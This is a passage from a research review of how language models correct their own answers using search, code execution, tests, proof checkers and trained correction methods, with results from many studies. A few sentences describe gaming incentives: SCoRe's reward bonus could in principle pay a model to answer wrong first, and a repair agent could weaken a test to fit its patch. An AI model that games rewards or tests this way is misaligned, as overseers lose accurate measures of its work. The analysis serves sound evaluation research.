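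A draft can also supply a detail that the next search needs. *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy* (Shao, Gong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model is asked for the height of the player who won an Australian football award in 2015. The first search identified the winner as Jesse Hogan but did not give his height, and the model wrote 198 cm in its draft. A second search, with this draft in the query, found Hogan's own page, which gives his height as 195 cm.

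Their experiment tests the reply unusually well because the draft could help only by changing what the search found. The first answer already used a search, both rounds retrieved five paragraphs, and the second prompt left out the draft. Exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.2% to 44.1%, and scores on five other benchmarks rose by 1.0 to 2.2 points. Each benchmark used at most 500 questions, so any one of the smaller gains could be due to chance, but all six scores rose. The gain was largest on questions that need several linked facts, where a partial answer should help most.

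The model in that study was text-davinci-003, and newer models may write better queries from the question alone. *CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) tested two recent models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model first answered from web search results. The system then searched again with the question, with the question plus the draft answer, and, for most questions about people, places, dates or numbers, with the draft answer alone. The model could keep or revise its answer, and a program rejected revisions that the quoted evidence did not support.

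Accuracy rose from 63.7% to 67.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.3% to 73.1% for GPT-5. In the Claude run, the system corrected 180 wrong answers (a recovery rate of only about 11%) and made eight correct answers wrong (a retention rate of 99.7%), so new errors offset few of the corrections.

This is strong evidence that a second search with cautious revision can improve an answer that already used search, but weaker evidence for draft-based queries, because the corrected answers drew on up to 20 snippets and the first answers on five at most. Huang and Deng controlled for this on 300 HotpotQA questions by repeating the second search with only the original question. The scores matched the full system's, at 76.0% for Claude and 71.7% for GPT-5. However, that version of HotpotQA supplies only about ten paragraphs per question, and the first search could keep ten, so there was little left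 for a better query to find. The same control on SimpleQA, with the open web to search, would be much more informative.

Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026), in *Return or Revise?*, compared a revised draft with an answer written after a search, on 25,870 questions. The drafts came from memory. For Llama 3.1 8B, the result depended on the quality of the search:

| Search method | Draft from memory | Search first | Draft revised after search |
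|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval (matches meaning) | 47.4 | 49.1 | 53.7 |
| BM25 (matches words) | 47.4 | 50.5 | 54.6 |
| BM25 with reranking | 47.4 | 55.9 | 57.8 |

Llama scored 4.5 points higher when it revised a draft than when it searched before answering with dense retrieval, but only 1.9 points higher with reranking, which puts the most relevant passages at the top. Having a draft may help more when search results are poor, because Llama was prompted to keep its draft unless the evidence clearly supported something else, while a model that searches first has no earlier answer to keep. OLMo 3 7B, by contrast, scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher when it searched first.

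Kashani Motlagh and colleagues then trained a model to choose between answers without knowing which were right. For Llama, choosing between the draft and the search-first answer gave 57.1% to 61.1% accuracy, about two points more than choosing between the draft and its revision. Adding the revision as a third option did not significantly improve accuracy. The search-first answer was less accurate overall than the revision, but it was more often right where the draft was wrong. The study did not test the fourth combination, revising an answer that had already used search.

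### Irrelevant, stale and misleading documents

Revising an answer using search results can also make a correct answer wrong. When asked for the second wife of Henry VIII, Llama first answered "Anne Boleyn". The top search result, about a film, referred to "his second wife, Anne Boleyn" but also mentioned Anne of Cleves, and Llama changed its answer to Anne of Cleves. With dense retrieval, revision made about 6% of Llama's correct drafts wrong overall, but 16.5% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer. With reranking, that share was 21.1%. Better ranking raises accuracy on average, but when the right answer is missing from the passages, it may give the model more convincing wrong answers.

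Checking for disagreement before revising offers some protection against unsupported edits. When Gao and colleagues removed this check from RARR, PaLM revised the passage for every snippet. In one example, the passage attributed the spread of a starfish to ocean currents, and the snippet described ships' ballast water as a common route for invasive species in general. PaLM replaced the currents with ballast water, although the snippet never mentioned the starfish.

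The check does not help when the evidence seems to contradict the draft but answers a different question. The full version of RARR changed the original broadcaster of an American police drama from NBC to MeTV, a channel that shows repeats. In another of Yu and colleagues' examples, the draft and the search-first answer both gave the right release date for the third season of *Grace and Frankie*. Adding the draft to the query brought up a passage with the dates of four seasons, and the model changed its answer to the date of the fourth. Draft-based queries can therefore mislead the model even when the draft is right.

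Old documents are a particular risk because they may once have been accurate. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information, found that retrieving only outdated passages did more harm than retrieving nothing relevant. Search results can also lead a model to give verdicts too readily. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025), GPT-4o could judge a claim true or false, or decline to decide. Adding search results raised its correct assessments by 20%, but also raised its wrong ones from 4.7% to 13%.

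### When bad evidence is worse than none

Even if bad documents lower accuracy, a system might still do better with unreliable search than with none. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blindly Trust It* with what they call a matched loop. An agent had up to eight steps to search, look up text on a page or give its final answer. The prompt, available actions and model settings stayed the same, and only the text returned by searches changed. The agent received the requested evidence in the clean condition and no evidence in the no-feedback condition, where it had to rely on memory.

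Three other conditions supplied bad evidence:

- **Shuffled:** every search returned off-target paragraphs.
- **Plausible:** every search returned pages on related topics that did not contain the supporting facts.
- **Conflicting:** the first search returned a misleading page, and later searches worked normally.

The tasks were HotpotQA, scored by word overlap with the reference answer (F1), and FEVER, in which the agent decides whether evidence supports a claim. The last column of the table is not from the paper but follows from its scores. It assumes that some questions get only clean results and the rest only shuffled ones, and gives the share of shuffled questions at which searching stops being better than no evidence:

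break-even share = (clean − no feedback) ÷ (clean − shuffled)

| Task | Model | Clean | No feedback | Shuffled | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 73% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
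| FEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 39% |

Shuffled evidence gave worse results than no evidence in every case. GPT-4o scored highest on HotpotQA but could tolerate the smallest share of bad searches before retrieval stopped helping, because it had more correct knowledge that bad evidence could override. That share is only a rough estimate, since Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 questions.

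Related but unhelpful pages, used in the plausible condition, did almost as much harm. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5 with them, far below its 22.3 with no evidence. It scored 39.1 in the conflicting condition, so one bad result did limited harm if later searches worked. A better search engine did not change the ordering of the conditions. When clean searches could return exactly the right pages, the clean score rose to 54.9, while the shuffled score stayed at 4.8.

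False beliefs probably aren't the only cause of the lowest scores. With shuffled evidence, GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its eight steps, so it may often have run out while still searching for relevant text. The FEVER scores of 3% and 11% are far below what random guessing among the labels would give. Some agents may never have chosen a label, or may have reported that the evidence was insufficient, which would be a sensible response to irrelevant text. Making the agent answer from memory after a few useless searches might recover much of the lost accuracy. The models all date from 2024, so newer ones may give up on bad evidence sooner.

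Zhang and colleagues tried two simple remedies. The first, warning the agent that its search results might be unreliable, helped only a little. The second repeated each query and accepted the evidence only if the results were consistent. For Qwen2.5-7B at high levels of corruption, this filter rejected nearly all the bad evidence, but the gain was limited. For Llama-3.1-8B, it made results worse. Once the filter had removed the evidence, the agent had to answer from memory, which was often no better.

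These agents searched before committing to an answer, so they had no draft to return to. A correction loop starts with a draft, and rejecting bad evidence can at best preserve it. Llama would keep its right answer if it rejected the passage that mentions Anne of Cleves, but a model that answered wrongly from memory would still be wrong after rejecting a misleading page, and would need to search again.

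## External tools: running, testing and proof-checking the answer

A tool computes its output from the model's answer, so changing one line of a program can change the result of running it. The text of a web page doesn't depend on the answer, although the answer may affect which page a search finds.

*Compile to Compress* (2026) expresses this as a function for Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs:

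Φ: C → M

Here C is the set of programs a model could submit and M is the set of compiler messages. The message depends on the program, but different faulty programs can produce the same message, so it doesn't always identify the error.

An interpreter supplies computation rather than facts about the world, so a model could in principle work out what a program will do without running it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which a language model imitates the Python interpreter step by step. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the system predicts test results with over 98% precision and recall. Real execution presumably matters more for longer programs, where imitation is less reliable.

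### Self-Debug: verdicts and error messages

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of feedback on code. The simplest is only a verdict of right or wrong. Unit-test feedback adds the error messages and outputs from failed tests. The model can also explain its code line by line, or write a trace of what it thinks the program would do on an example input. The model then revises the program, for up to ten rounds.

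The experiments used three tasks. In TransCoder, the model translates 560 C++ functions into Python and can see ten tests for each. MBPP has 500 problems, each with one test that the model can see and two hidden tests used for scoring. In Spider, the model writes database queries without any tests. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on TransCoder and MBPP.

| Feedback | TransCoder, Codex | TransCoder, GPT-4 | MBPP, Codex | MBPP, GPT-4 |
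|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial program) | 80.4 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 72.8 |
| Model's own trace, no tests run | 83.9 | 78.4 | 66.2 | 76.4 |
| Verdict from the tests | 89.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 | 78.8 |
| Test results | 91.6 | 88.8 | 69.4 | 80.6 |
| Test results and explanation | 92.5 | 90.4 | 69.8 | 80.4 |

On TransCoder, most of the improvement depended on running the tests. GPT-4 gained 3.6 points from the verdict and another 7.9 from the test results, while Codex got most of its gain from the verdict alone. On MBPP, both models got about half their gain without running anything.

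On Spider, the model was given the first two rows that its query returned, but no expected output to compare them with. Codex's accuracy rose from 81.3% to 84.1% when it explained its queries, and the other three models gained about one point or less. Running a program is of limited use when the correct output is unknown.

The TransCoder loop revises only programs that fail a test, and the same ten tests determine the final score. The score therefore cannot fall, just as it cannot fall when an answer key is used to choose which answers to revise. The feedback is still fair, because the tests are part of the task and a user would have them. But the score does not show whether a translation works on other inputs. MBPP gives better evidence of this because it has two hidden tests.

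### CRITIC: removing the tool

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, tested a loop in which the model checks its answer with a tool, writes a critique and revises. It used Google search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. A control run kept the prompts but removed the tool's output. Another run revised only wrong answers, which requires the answer key. These are the percentages of correct answers for ChatGPT:

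| Benchmark | Tool | Initial answer | Loop without tool | Loop with tool | With tool and answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | search | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 | 69.6 |
| TriviaQA | search | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 80.9 |
| HotpotQA | search | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 | 44.3 |
| GSM8K | interpreter | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 83.9 |
| SVAMP | interpreter | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 89.0 |
| TabMWP | interpreter | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 94.0 |

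Most of the gain on the factual questions comes from search, but the initial answers came from memory, so the comparison favours CRITIC. Gou and colleagues also applied CRITIC to answers from ReAct, a method that searches while it reasons. ChatGPT's score then rose from 52.0% to 60.4% on AmbigNQ and fell from 39.1% to 37.9% on HotpotQA. On TriviaQA it gained 11.8 points, but ReAct's initial 63.7% was nine points below the score from memory, so most of the gain only recovered that loss.

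The interpreter contributed much less. Without it, ChatGPT kept 4.5 points of its 5.7-point gain on GSM8K and 12 points of its 14-point gain on TabMWP, a set of word problems about tables. But on GSM8K, the older text-davinci-003 gained 2.1 points with the interpreter and lost 1.8 without it. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, text-davinci-003 lost 3.3 points either way.

Gou and colleagues conclude that external feedback is crucial for consistent improvement. Their search results support this better than their interpreter results. An interpreter, like the calculator in the yogurt example, can check the arithmetic but not whether it was the right calculation. The rest of the TabMWP gain must come from something else in the correction step, perhaps the worked examples in its prompt or another attempt.

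A third experiment used Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity. The models continued each of 1,000 prompts 25 times. With the API's feedback, the share of prompts for which at least one of ChatGPT's continuations scored above 50% fell from 19.2% to 4.0%. When ChatGPT scored its own text instead, the share rose to 22.3%.

However, the same API's scores served as the feedback, the stopping rule and the measure of success. The setup is realistic because anyone can call the API, but the result shows only that a model can revise text until it scores well on that API. Showing that the text became less offensive would require a different classifier or human readers.

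### Tests the model writes itself

Coding tasks often come with no tests. In Reflexion, Shinn and colleagues had GPT-4 write up to six tests from the problem description, run its program on them and reflect on any failures before trying again. Accuracy rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP.

The quality of the tests explains much of the difference. About 1% of the HumanEval programs that passed GPT-4's tests were wrong, compared with 16% on MBPP, where the loop often stopped at a faulty program. Of the programs that failed the tests, 40% on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP were correct. Shinn and colleagues prefer such false alarms to missed errors, because the model may realise that the test is wrong and keep its program.

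In another experiment, on 50 hard programming problems in Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% at first, 52% when it reflected without tests, 60% when it had tests but did not reflect, and 68% with both. The combination seems to matter, though the gain from 60% to 68% is only four problems.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) object in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* that Reflexion checked programs against the hidden tests before repairing them. That would make part of the feedback an oracle. But the objection is hard to reconcile with Reflexion's lower score on MBPP, because a check that left every correct first program unchanged would have prevented the drop, unless the baseline came from a separate run.

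Chen and colleagues had four models from 2024 revise their code using results from tests the models wrote themselves. The models struggled to improve on HumanEval and MBPP but showed some promise on harder competition problems. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to wrong tests, which can give false verdicts. The models did better when they received no verdict and instead saw the values of variables during execution, which are accurate even if the model misinterprets them.

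### What each signal establishes

A passing result is only as trustworthy as the source of the expected output. Mughal and Bilal (2026) base their review of 83 studies, *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, on this idea. In software testing, a "test oracle" is whatever decides if an output is correct, a broader idea than oracle feedback. Just over half of the studies reached verdicts without a specification of what the program should do. The ranking below applies the same idea to correction, from the weakest signal to the strongest.

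| Signal | What it establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs | It is well formed and did not crash on this input | Any of its outputs |
| It passes tests the model wrote | It matches the model's understanding of the task on those inputs | That understanding, and all other inputs |
| It passes tests stated in the task | It gives the required output on those inputs | All other inputs |
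| A proof checker accepts the proof | The formal statement holds in every case it covers | Whether the statement expresses what people meant |

Tests supplied with the task rank above tests the model writes because they are more authoritative, though six sensible tests from the model may catch more bugs than the task's single example.

Mughal and Bilal's running example, a function that identifies leap years, makes the differences concrete. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for those divisible by 100 but not by 400. Suppose a task includes two tests and the model writes this program:

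```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
```

The program passes both tests but is wrong about 1900, which was not a leap year. If the model treats every fourth year as a leap year, it may add a test that expects `True` for 1900, which its program will also pass. A correct program would fail this test, and a model that changed the program to pass it would introduce a bug. A correct test for 1900 would expose the original bug, but the model could fix it by excluding every year divisible by 100, which would make the program wrong about 2000.

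### Visible tests and hidden tests

A test stated in the task is fair feedback because the user supplied it. The hidden tests that a benchmark uses for grading are ground truth, so showing their results to the model is oracle feedback. When Chen, Tao and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet these results on a stricter version of MBPP, its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 86.0% in two rounds. Accuracy reached 83.3% when they told the model only whether its code passed the hidden tests.

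More rounds of correction cannot fix errors that the visible tests miss. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible functional and security test failed the hidden ones. One program for validating web addresses missed cases such as deeply nested subdomains. In one set of 55 tasks, all of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first programs passed the visible tests, so the loop revised none of them, but five failed the hidden tests.

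Even hidden tests may cover only part of what the task requires. *SWE-Gate* (2026) gave coding agents bugs to fix and code-review constraints to follow, then tested for both. Of 644 patches that passed the functional tests, 221 violated the constraints. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) had agents write new tests for programming-contest problems, and found submissions that had passed every official test but failed on other valid inputs. "Ground truth" in coding research therefore means the best available grader, which can still accept incorrect code.

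In a real project, which tests are visible and which are hidden also changes over time. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives agents a series of requests on the same code. In one run, the grading tests for earlier requests stayed in the code base, which raised the scores of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 by four to five points. These tests guard against breaking old features, but they also reveal names and conventions that later grading relies on. A developer joining an established project would normally have such tests, though a benchmark designer may regard this as a leak.

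### What a proof checker certifies

A proof passes only if the checker accepts every step, so proof checking avoids the main weakness of tests, which cover only selected inputs. The checker's error messages are also useful for repair. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, built a dataset of 260,000 broken Lean proofs with compiler messages, corrections and explanations. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on it, which repaired more proofs in one attempt than the strongest open-source baseline. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) describes a system that repairs individual steps during a proof search and abandons a step after a limited number of failed attempts.

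A self-correction loop that stops when a proof checker accepts the proof never changes a valid proof. An answer key also keeps the model from changing correct answers, but it is available only in benchmarks, whereas mathematicians can use a proof checker in their own work.

The remaining risk is that the proved statement may not describe what the program should do. Lean would accept a proof that the faulty leap-year program returns `True` exactly when the year is divisible by 4, even though the Gregorian calendar uses a different rule.

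Such a slip can be small, as Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If the formal version allowed x to be zero, it would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the checker would reject any attempted proof. An error that makes the theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous because the checker would accept the proof. For example, if the formal version required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no n would qualify and the statement would be trivially true.

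A reader can check a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few minutes. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, takes much longer to check because it refers to several infinite families and 26 exceptional groups. A proof checker would not detect a definition that described the wrong group, so people still have to review the definitions, though not the proof.

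### Can a first answer use an interpreter?

Kamoi and colleagues class Self-Debug, CRITIC and Reflexion's coding experiment as fair on the grounds that a model cannot easily use an interpreter to improve its first answer. That holds for error messages but not for the interpreter in general.

CRITIC's mathematics experiment is a counterexample, because its initial answers were programs that the interpreter ran to calculate the result. Self-Debug has a more telling one. On MBPP, a single program from Codex was correct 61.4% of the time. When Chen, Lin and colleagues sampled ten programs, discarded those that failed the visible test and chose the most common output from the rest, accuracy rose to 72.2% without any revision.

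Debugging with test results and explanations added 8.4 points when it started from a single program, but 3.4 points when it started from a program selected by execution from ten samples. More than half of the reported gain therefore disappears if the best possible initial answer includes selection by execution. Generating ten samples also takes more compute than generating one, a difference that comparisons at equal budget would account for.

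Coding agents make the exemption even harder to apply. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task before submitting a patch. Treating the first edit as the initial answer would measure correction from an unfinished draft, but using the submission instead would leave out most of the correction. It makes more sense to vary the feedback available to the same agent.

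### Varying the feedback that agents receive

Lin and colleagues did this with three agents and 200 SWE-bench tasks under five conditions, for a total of 3,000 runs. In the strictest condition, the prompt prohibited running tests and the project's software dependencies were missing. In the least strict, agents could run whatever they wanted. The three conditions in between were two limited budgets and an instruction to keep costs in mind. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in three of these conditions.

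| Agent and model | Task set | Prohibited | Budget of one test run | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63 | 61 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64 | 64 | 67 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74 | 68 | 73 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73 | 72 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7 | 14 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | 13 | 17 | 14 |

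Unrestricted execution added an average of 1.25 points for the two commercial agents, which was not statistically significant. Claude Code used less than half as many tokens without unrestricted execution. OpenCode did best with a budget of one run, apparently because test output filled its limited context when it was allowed more runs.

The study does not show that execution is useless. With 100 tasks in each cell, only the Codex result on Verified was precise enough to rule out a difference of five points. When Lin and colleagues completely blocked test commands for Claude Code on Verified, the gap was four points. The models may also have seen some of the fixes in training. Lin and colleagues reply that Qwen's training data predates Verified, but this is weak reassurance because Verified was selected from an older set of public bug fixes.

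The most informative finding comes from tasks that the commercial agents failed both with and without execution. When the agents had tested their patches on these tasks, at least one of their own test runs had passed in 81% of cases for Claude Code and 100% for Codex. The feedback from these tests did not reveal what was wrong with the patches.

Telling agents to write more tests doesn't seem to solve this. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, ran four models on 500 tasks with prompts that encouraged or discouraged new test files. The prompts changed the number of tasks solved by at most 13, and no change was significant. In the ordinary runs, GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Agents could still run existing tests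 or short scripts, so the experiment varied only the writing of test files. These files contained more statements that print values than check them, which suggests that agents often write tests to see what the code does.

Better tests do help. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used the same repair agent throughout and changed only the source of its tests. A separate agent wrote a test from the bug report without seeing the patch. If the test failed on the original buggy code, the repair agent could revise its patch up to five times but could not edit the test. Both agents used Qwen-3.5-35B unless the table lists another model. A test is "valid" if it fails on the buggy code and passes on the official fix.

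| Source of the tests | Valid tests | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.2% |
| Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| Benchmark's hidden tests | – | 69.4% |

The agent could already run code before its first patch, so its initial answer was much stronger than those in the 2023 experiments. Feedback from poor tests made the results worse, while feedback from good tests produced half the gain of the hidden tests. This also helps to explain the small effect that Lin and colleagues found, since unrestricted execution gives an agent more chances to run tests but does not improve the tests.

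Using separate agents for repair and testing keeps the repair agent from weakening a test to suit its patch, but both agents can still misread the bug report in the same way. Tao and colleagues describe a bug that occurs only with an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case may fix and test the code only for non-empty lists, so the patch passes while the bug remains.

Tests from a strong model can also be too narrow. When GPT-5.6 both wrote the tests and repaired the code, the share of tasks solved rose from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Using the hidden tests as feedback raised the Pro score to 73.4%, so GPT-5.6 could fix many more bugs when the feedback was right. Tao and colleagues suggest that Pro tasks require more separate behaviours than one generated test covers. The average Pro task has about 14 hidden tests for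 the requested change, compared with three in Verified.

Self-written tests become even less informative when an agent builds on its own earlier work. *FeatureArc* (2026) has agents add features to a program in stages. Agents finished 73.8% of stages with their own test passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new feature. Of the stages where the agent's own test failed, 45.2% still passed the hidden tests. When the previous stage had failed, only 24.5% of the stages that finished with the agent's own test passing also passed the hidden tests.

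## Trained correctors, other models and people: cases the four categories leave open

Many correction systems do not fit neatly into one of the four categories. For example, developers may have used an answer key to train a model to correct itself, a second model may write the critique, or a person may point out the mistake.

### Placing the unclear cases

In most of these cases, the information that reaches the correction loop at inference determines the category, and a separate note records what went into training. A model that reviews its answer using only the question is doing intrinsic self-correction, even if it was trained with an answer key, because the key is not available when someone uses the model on a new question.

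Excluding models trained on ground truth would also leave almost no models in the intrinsic category, because developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers to problems with known solutions. The note about training still matters, because success after such training shows only that a model can learn to correct itself.

Feedback from another model or a person needs its own label and a statement of what information the critic had. If the critic had the answer key, the feedback counts as oracle feedback, whether it came from a model or a person.

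The surveys place these cases differently:

| Source of feedback | Pan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Kamoi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, fine-tuned to correct | Self-feedback | Intrinsic, by their definition | Fine-tuning, a separate source |
| Separately trained critic | External | External | Fine-tuning, "cross-model" |
| Stronger model | External | External | Listed with oracle information |
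| Person | Human, separate from automated feedback | External | Listed with oracle information |

Pan and colleagues come closest to the rule, because they classify the timing of a correction (during training, during generation or afterwards) separately from the source of the feedback. Kamoi and colleagues do not make clear whether human feedback and stronger models are kinds of oracle information or alternatives to it. They also class a model trained to correct itself as fair-asymmetric rather than intrinsic, because they count fine-tuning as a resource.

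### Learning from written critiques

The most direct way to train a corrector is to show it examples of good critiques and revisions. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models on human demonstrations of several tasks at once: summarizing one aspect of a text, judging whether a summary has flaws, criticizing it and rewriting it. In one example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique is that the setting is a video game, and the revision adds "in the video game Minecraft".

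Since one model learned all the tasks, the critic had no information that the summarizer lacked. At inference, this is intrinsic self-correction. Kamoi and colleagues count about 100,000 items of human feedback in the training data.

Large models improved their summaries by revising them, while small ones gained little or nothing. Critiques helped more than a plain request to improve the summary only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. The model also compared each revision with the original and could keep the original, which helps it avoid replacing a good summary with a worse one, without needing an answer key. Without that option, small models did very badly at revising from critiques.

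Human critiques are expensive, so Ye, Jo and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write 178,000 examples for training SelFee. For the roughly 72,000 examples from the mathematics, coding and general-task collections, ChatGPT had the correct answer when it wrote its feedback. Correct answers therefore shaped about 40% of the training data, although SelFee receives none when it runs.

When required to revise its answers at least three times, the 7-billion-parameter SelFee reached 101.4% of ChatGPT's score, compared with 98.2% for the 13-billion-parameter version without required revisions. But the test had only 80 queries, with GPT-4 as the judge, and Ye and colleagues call the evaluation unreliable. They also report that SelFee remained weak at mathematics, reasoning, facts and code. Repeated revision may produce fuller answers that GPT-4 prefers, so the result is poor evidence that the model corrects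 errors.

Of the other supervised systems in Kamoi and colleagues' survey, REFINER, which trains a small critic, uses the fewest training examples (20,000 to 30,000 synthetic ones), and Volcano, which answers questions about images, uses the most (274,000). Kamoi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works with large datasets and that its effect with small ones is largely unexplored.

### SCoRe: rewarding improvement between attempts

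A model can also learn from its own corrections. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first tried this with ordinary fine-tuning of Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems. One method, STaR, trained the model on its successful corrections, and another trained it on its wrong answers paired with right ones. The table shows these methods alongside their own, SCoRe. All figures are percentages of the 500 test problems.

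| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, plus right answers left right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong–right pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Wrong–right pairs, plus right answers left right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

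STaR's training examples all turned a wrong answer into a right one, so none left a correct answer unchanged. Adding examples that did prevented most changes from right to wrong, but also most changes from wrong to right. Adding them to the paired data prevented both kinds of change completely.

Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that the training examples contain the original model's mistakes, while the trained model makes different ones. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's answers and worse at correcting its own.

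They call the second problem behaviour collapse. A model can do equally well on the training data by improving its answer on the second attempt or by giving its best answer first and repeating it, which is easier to learn. Standard reinforcement learning avoids the first problem because the model trains on its current mistakes, but it did not prevent collapse. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow.

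SCoRe's first stage keeps the attempts distinct by holding first answers close to the original model's. The second adds a bonus for progress to the reward for both attempts:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, the totals are:

| First attempt, second attempt | Reward without bonus | Reward with bonus |
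|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | 3 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 |

With the bonus, changing a right answer to a wrong one earns less reward than giving two wrong answers. A wrong answer followed by a right one also earns more than two right ones, so a model could in principle raise its reward by getting its first attempt wrong. That does not seem to have happened on MATH, where first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

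The paper's abstract reports a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction on MATH. Self-correction raised the SCoRe-trained model's accuracy by 4.4 points and lowered the untrained model's by 11.2. Most of the improvement, 14.4 points, comes from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 points come from fixing more wrong answers. The trained model kept 98% of its right answers, compared with 70% for the untrained model, and fixed 14.5% of its wrong ones, compared with about 10%.

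A version trained to answer only once scored 61.8% on its first attempt. SCoRe's final score of 64.4% is 2.6 points, or 13 problems, above that stronger baseline. Removing the first stage lowered the final score by 3.0 points, and removing the bonus lowered it by 1.8. Both the stage and the bonus probably help, but the differences are small for a test of this size.

The gain on code was larger. Kumar and colleagues trained a Gemini 1.0 Pro model on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval, where its accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 53.7% to 56.7%. They do not report results on this task for a model trained to answer only once, which would be the fairest comparison.

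SCoRe is intrinsic under the placing rule. At inference, the model receives only the statement that "there might be an error in the solution above", whether or not there is one. The training note would record that an answer checker or a set of tests graded every attempt during training, which covered a single round of correction.

### Revision inside a chain of reasoning

Under the same rule, a reasoning model's revisions are intrinsic if it uses no outside help while it reasons. Searching the web changes the category to external knowledge, and running code changes it to external tools. The gain from these revisions is harder to measure because the model may abandon several ideas before it answers, and there is no separate initial answer to compare with.

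One solution is to treat the first candidate answer in the reasoning as the initial answer, as Guo and colleagues did for rebus puzzles. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) did the same in *First Try Matters* for eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. A separate model located the candidate answers, and human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of its extractions.

Over 90% of the passages between one candidate answer and the next changed neither the answer nor its correctness. In most cases, under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reconsidered more often on easy problems than on hard ones.

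The 2% counts passages that followed right answers, where there was nothing to repair, so it is not a recovery rate. The method also misses mistakes that a model fixes before it reaches a first candidate answer, so it does not measure all the correction inside a chain. The study does show that continuing after an answer adds little on these benchmarks.

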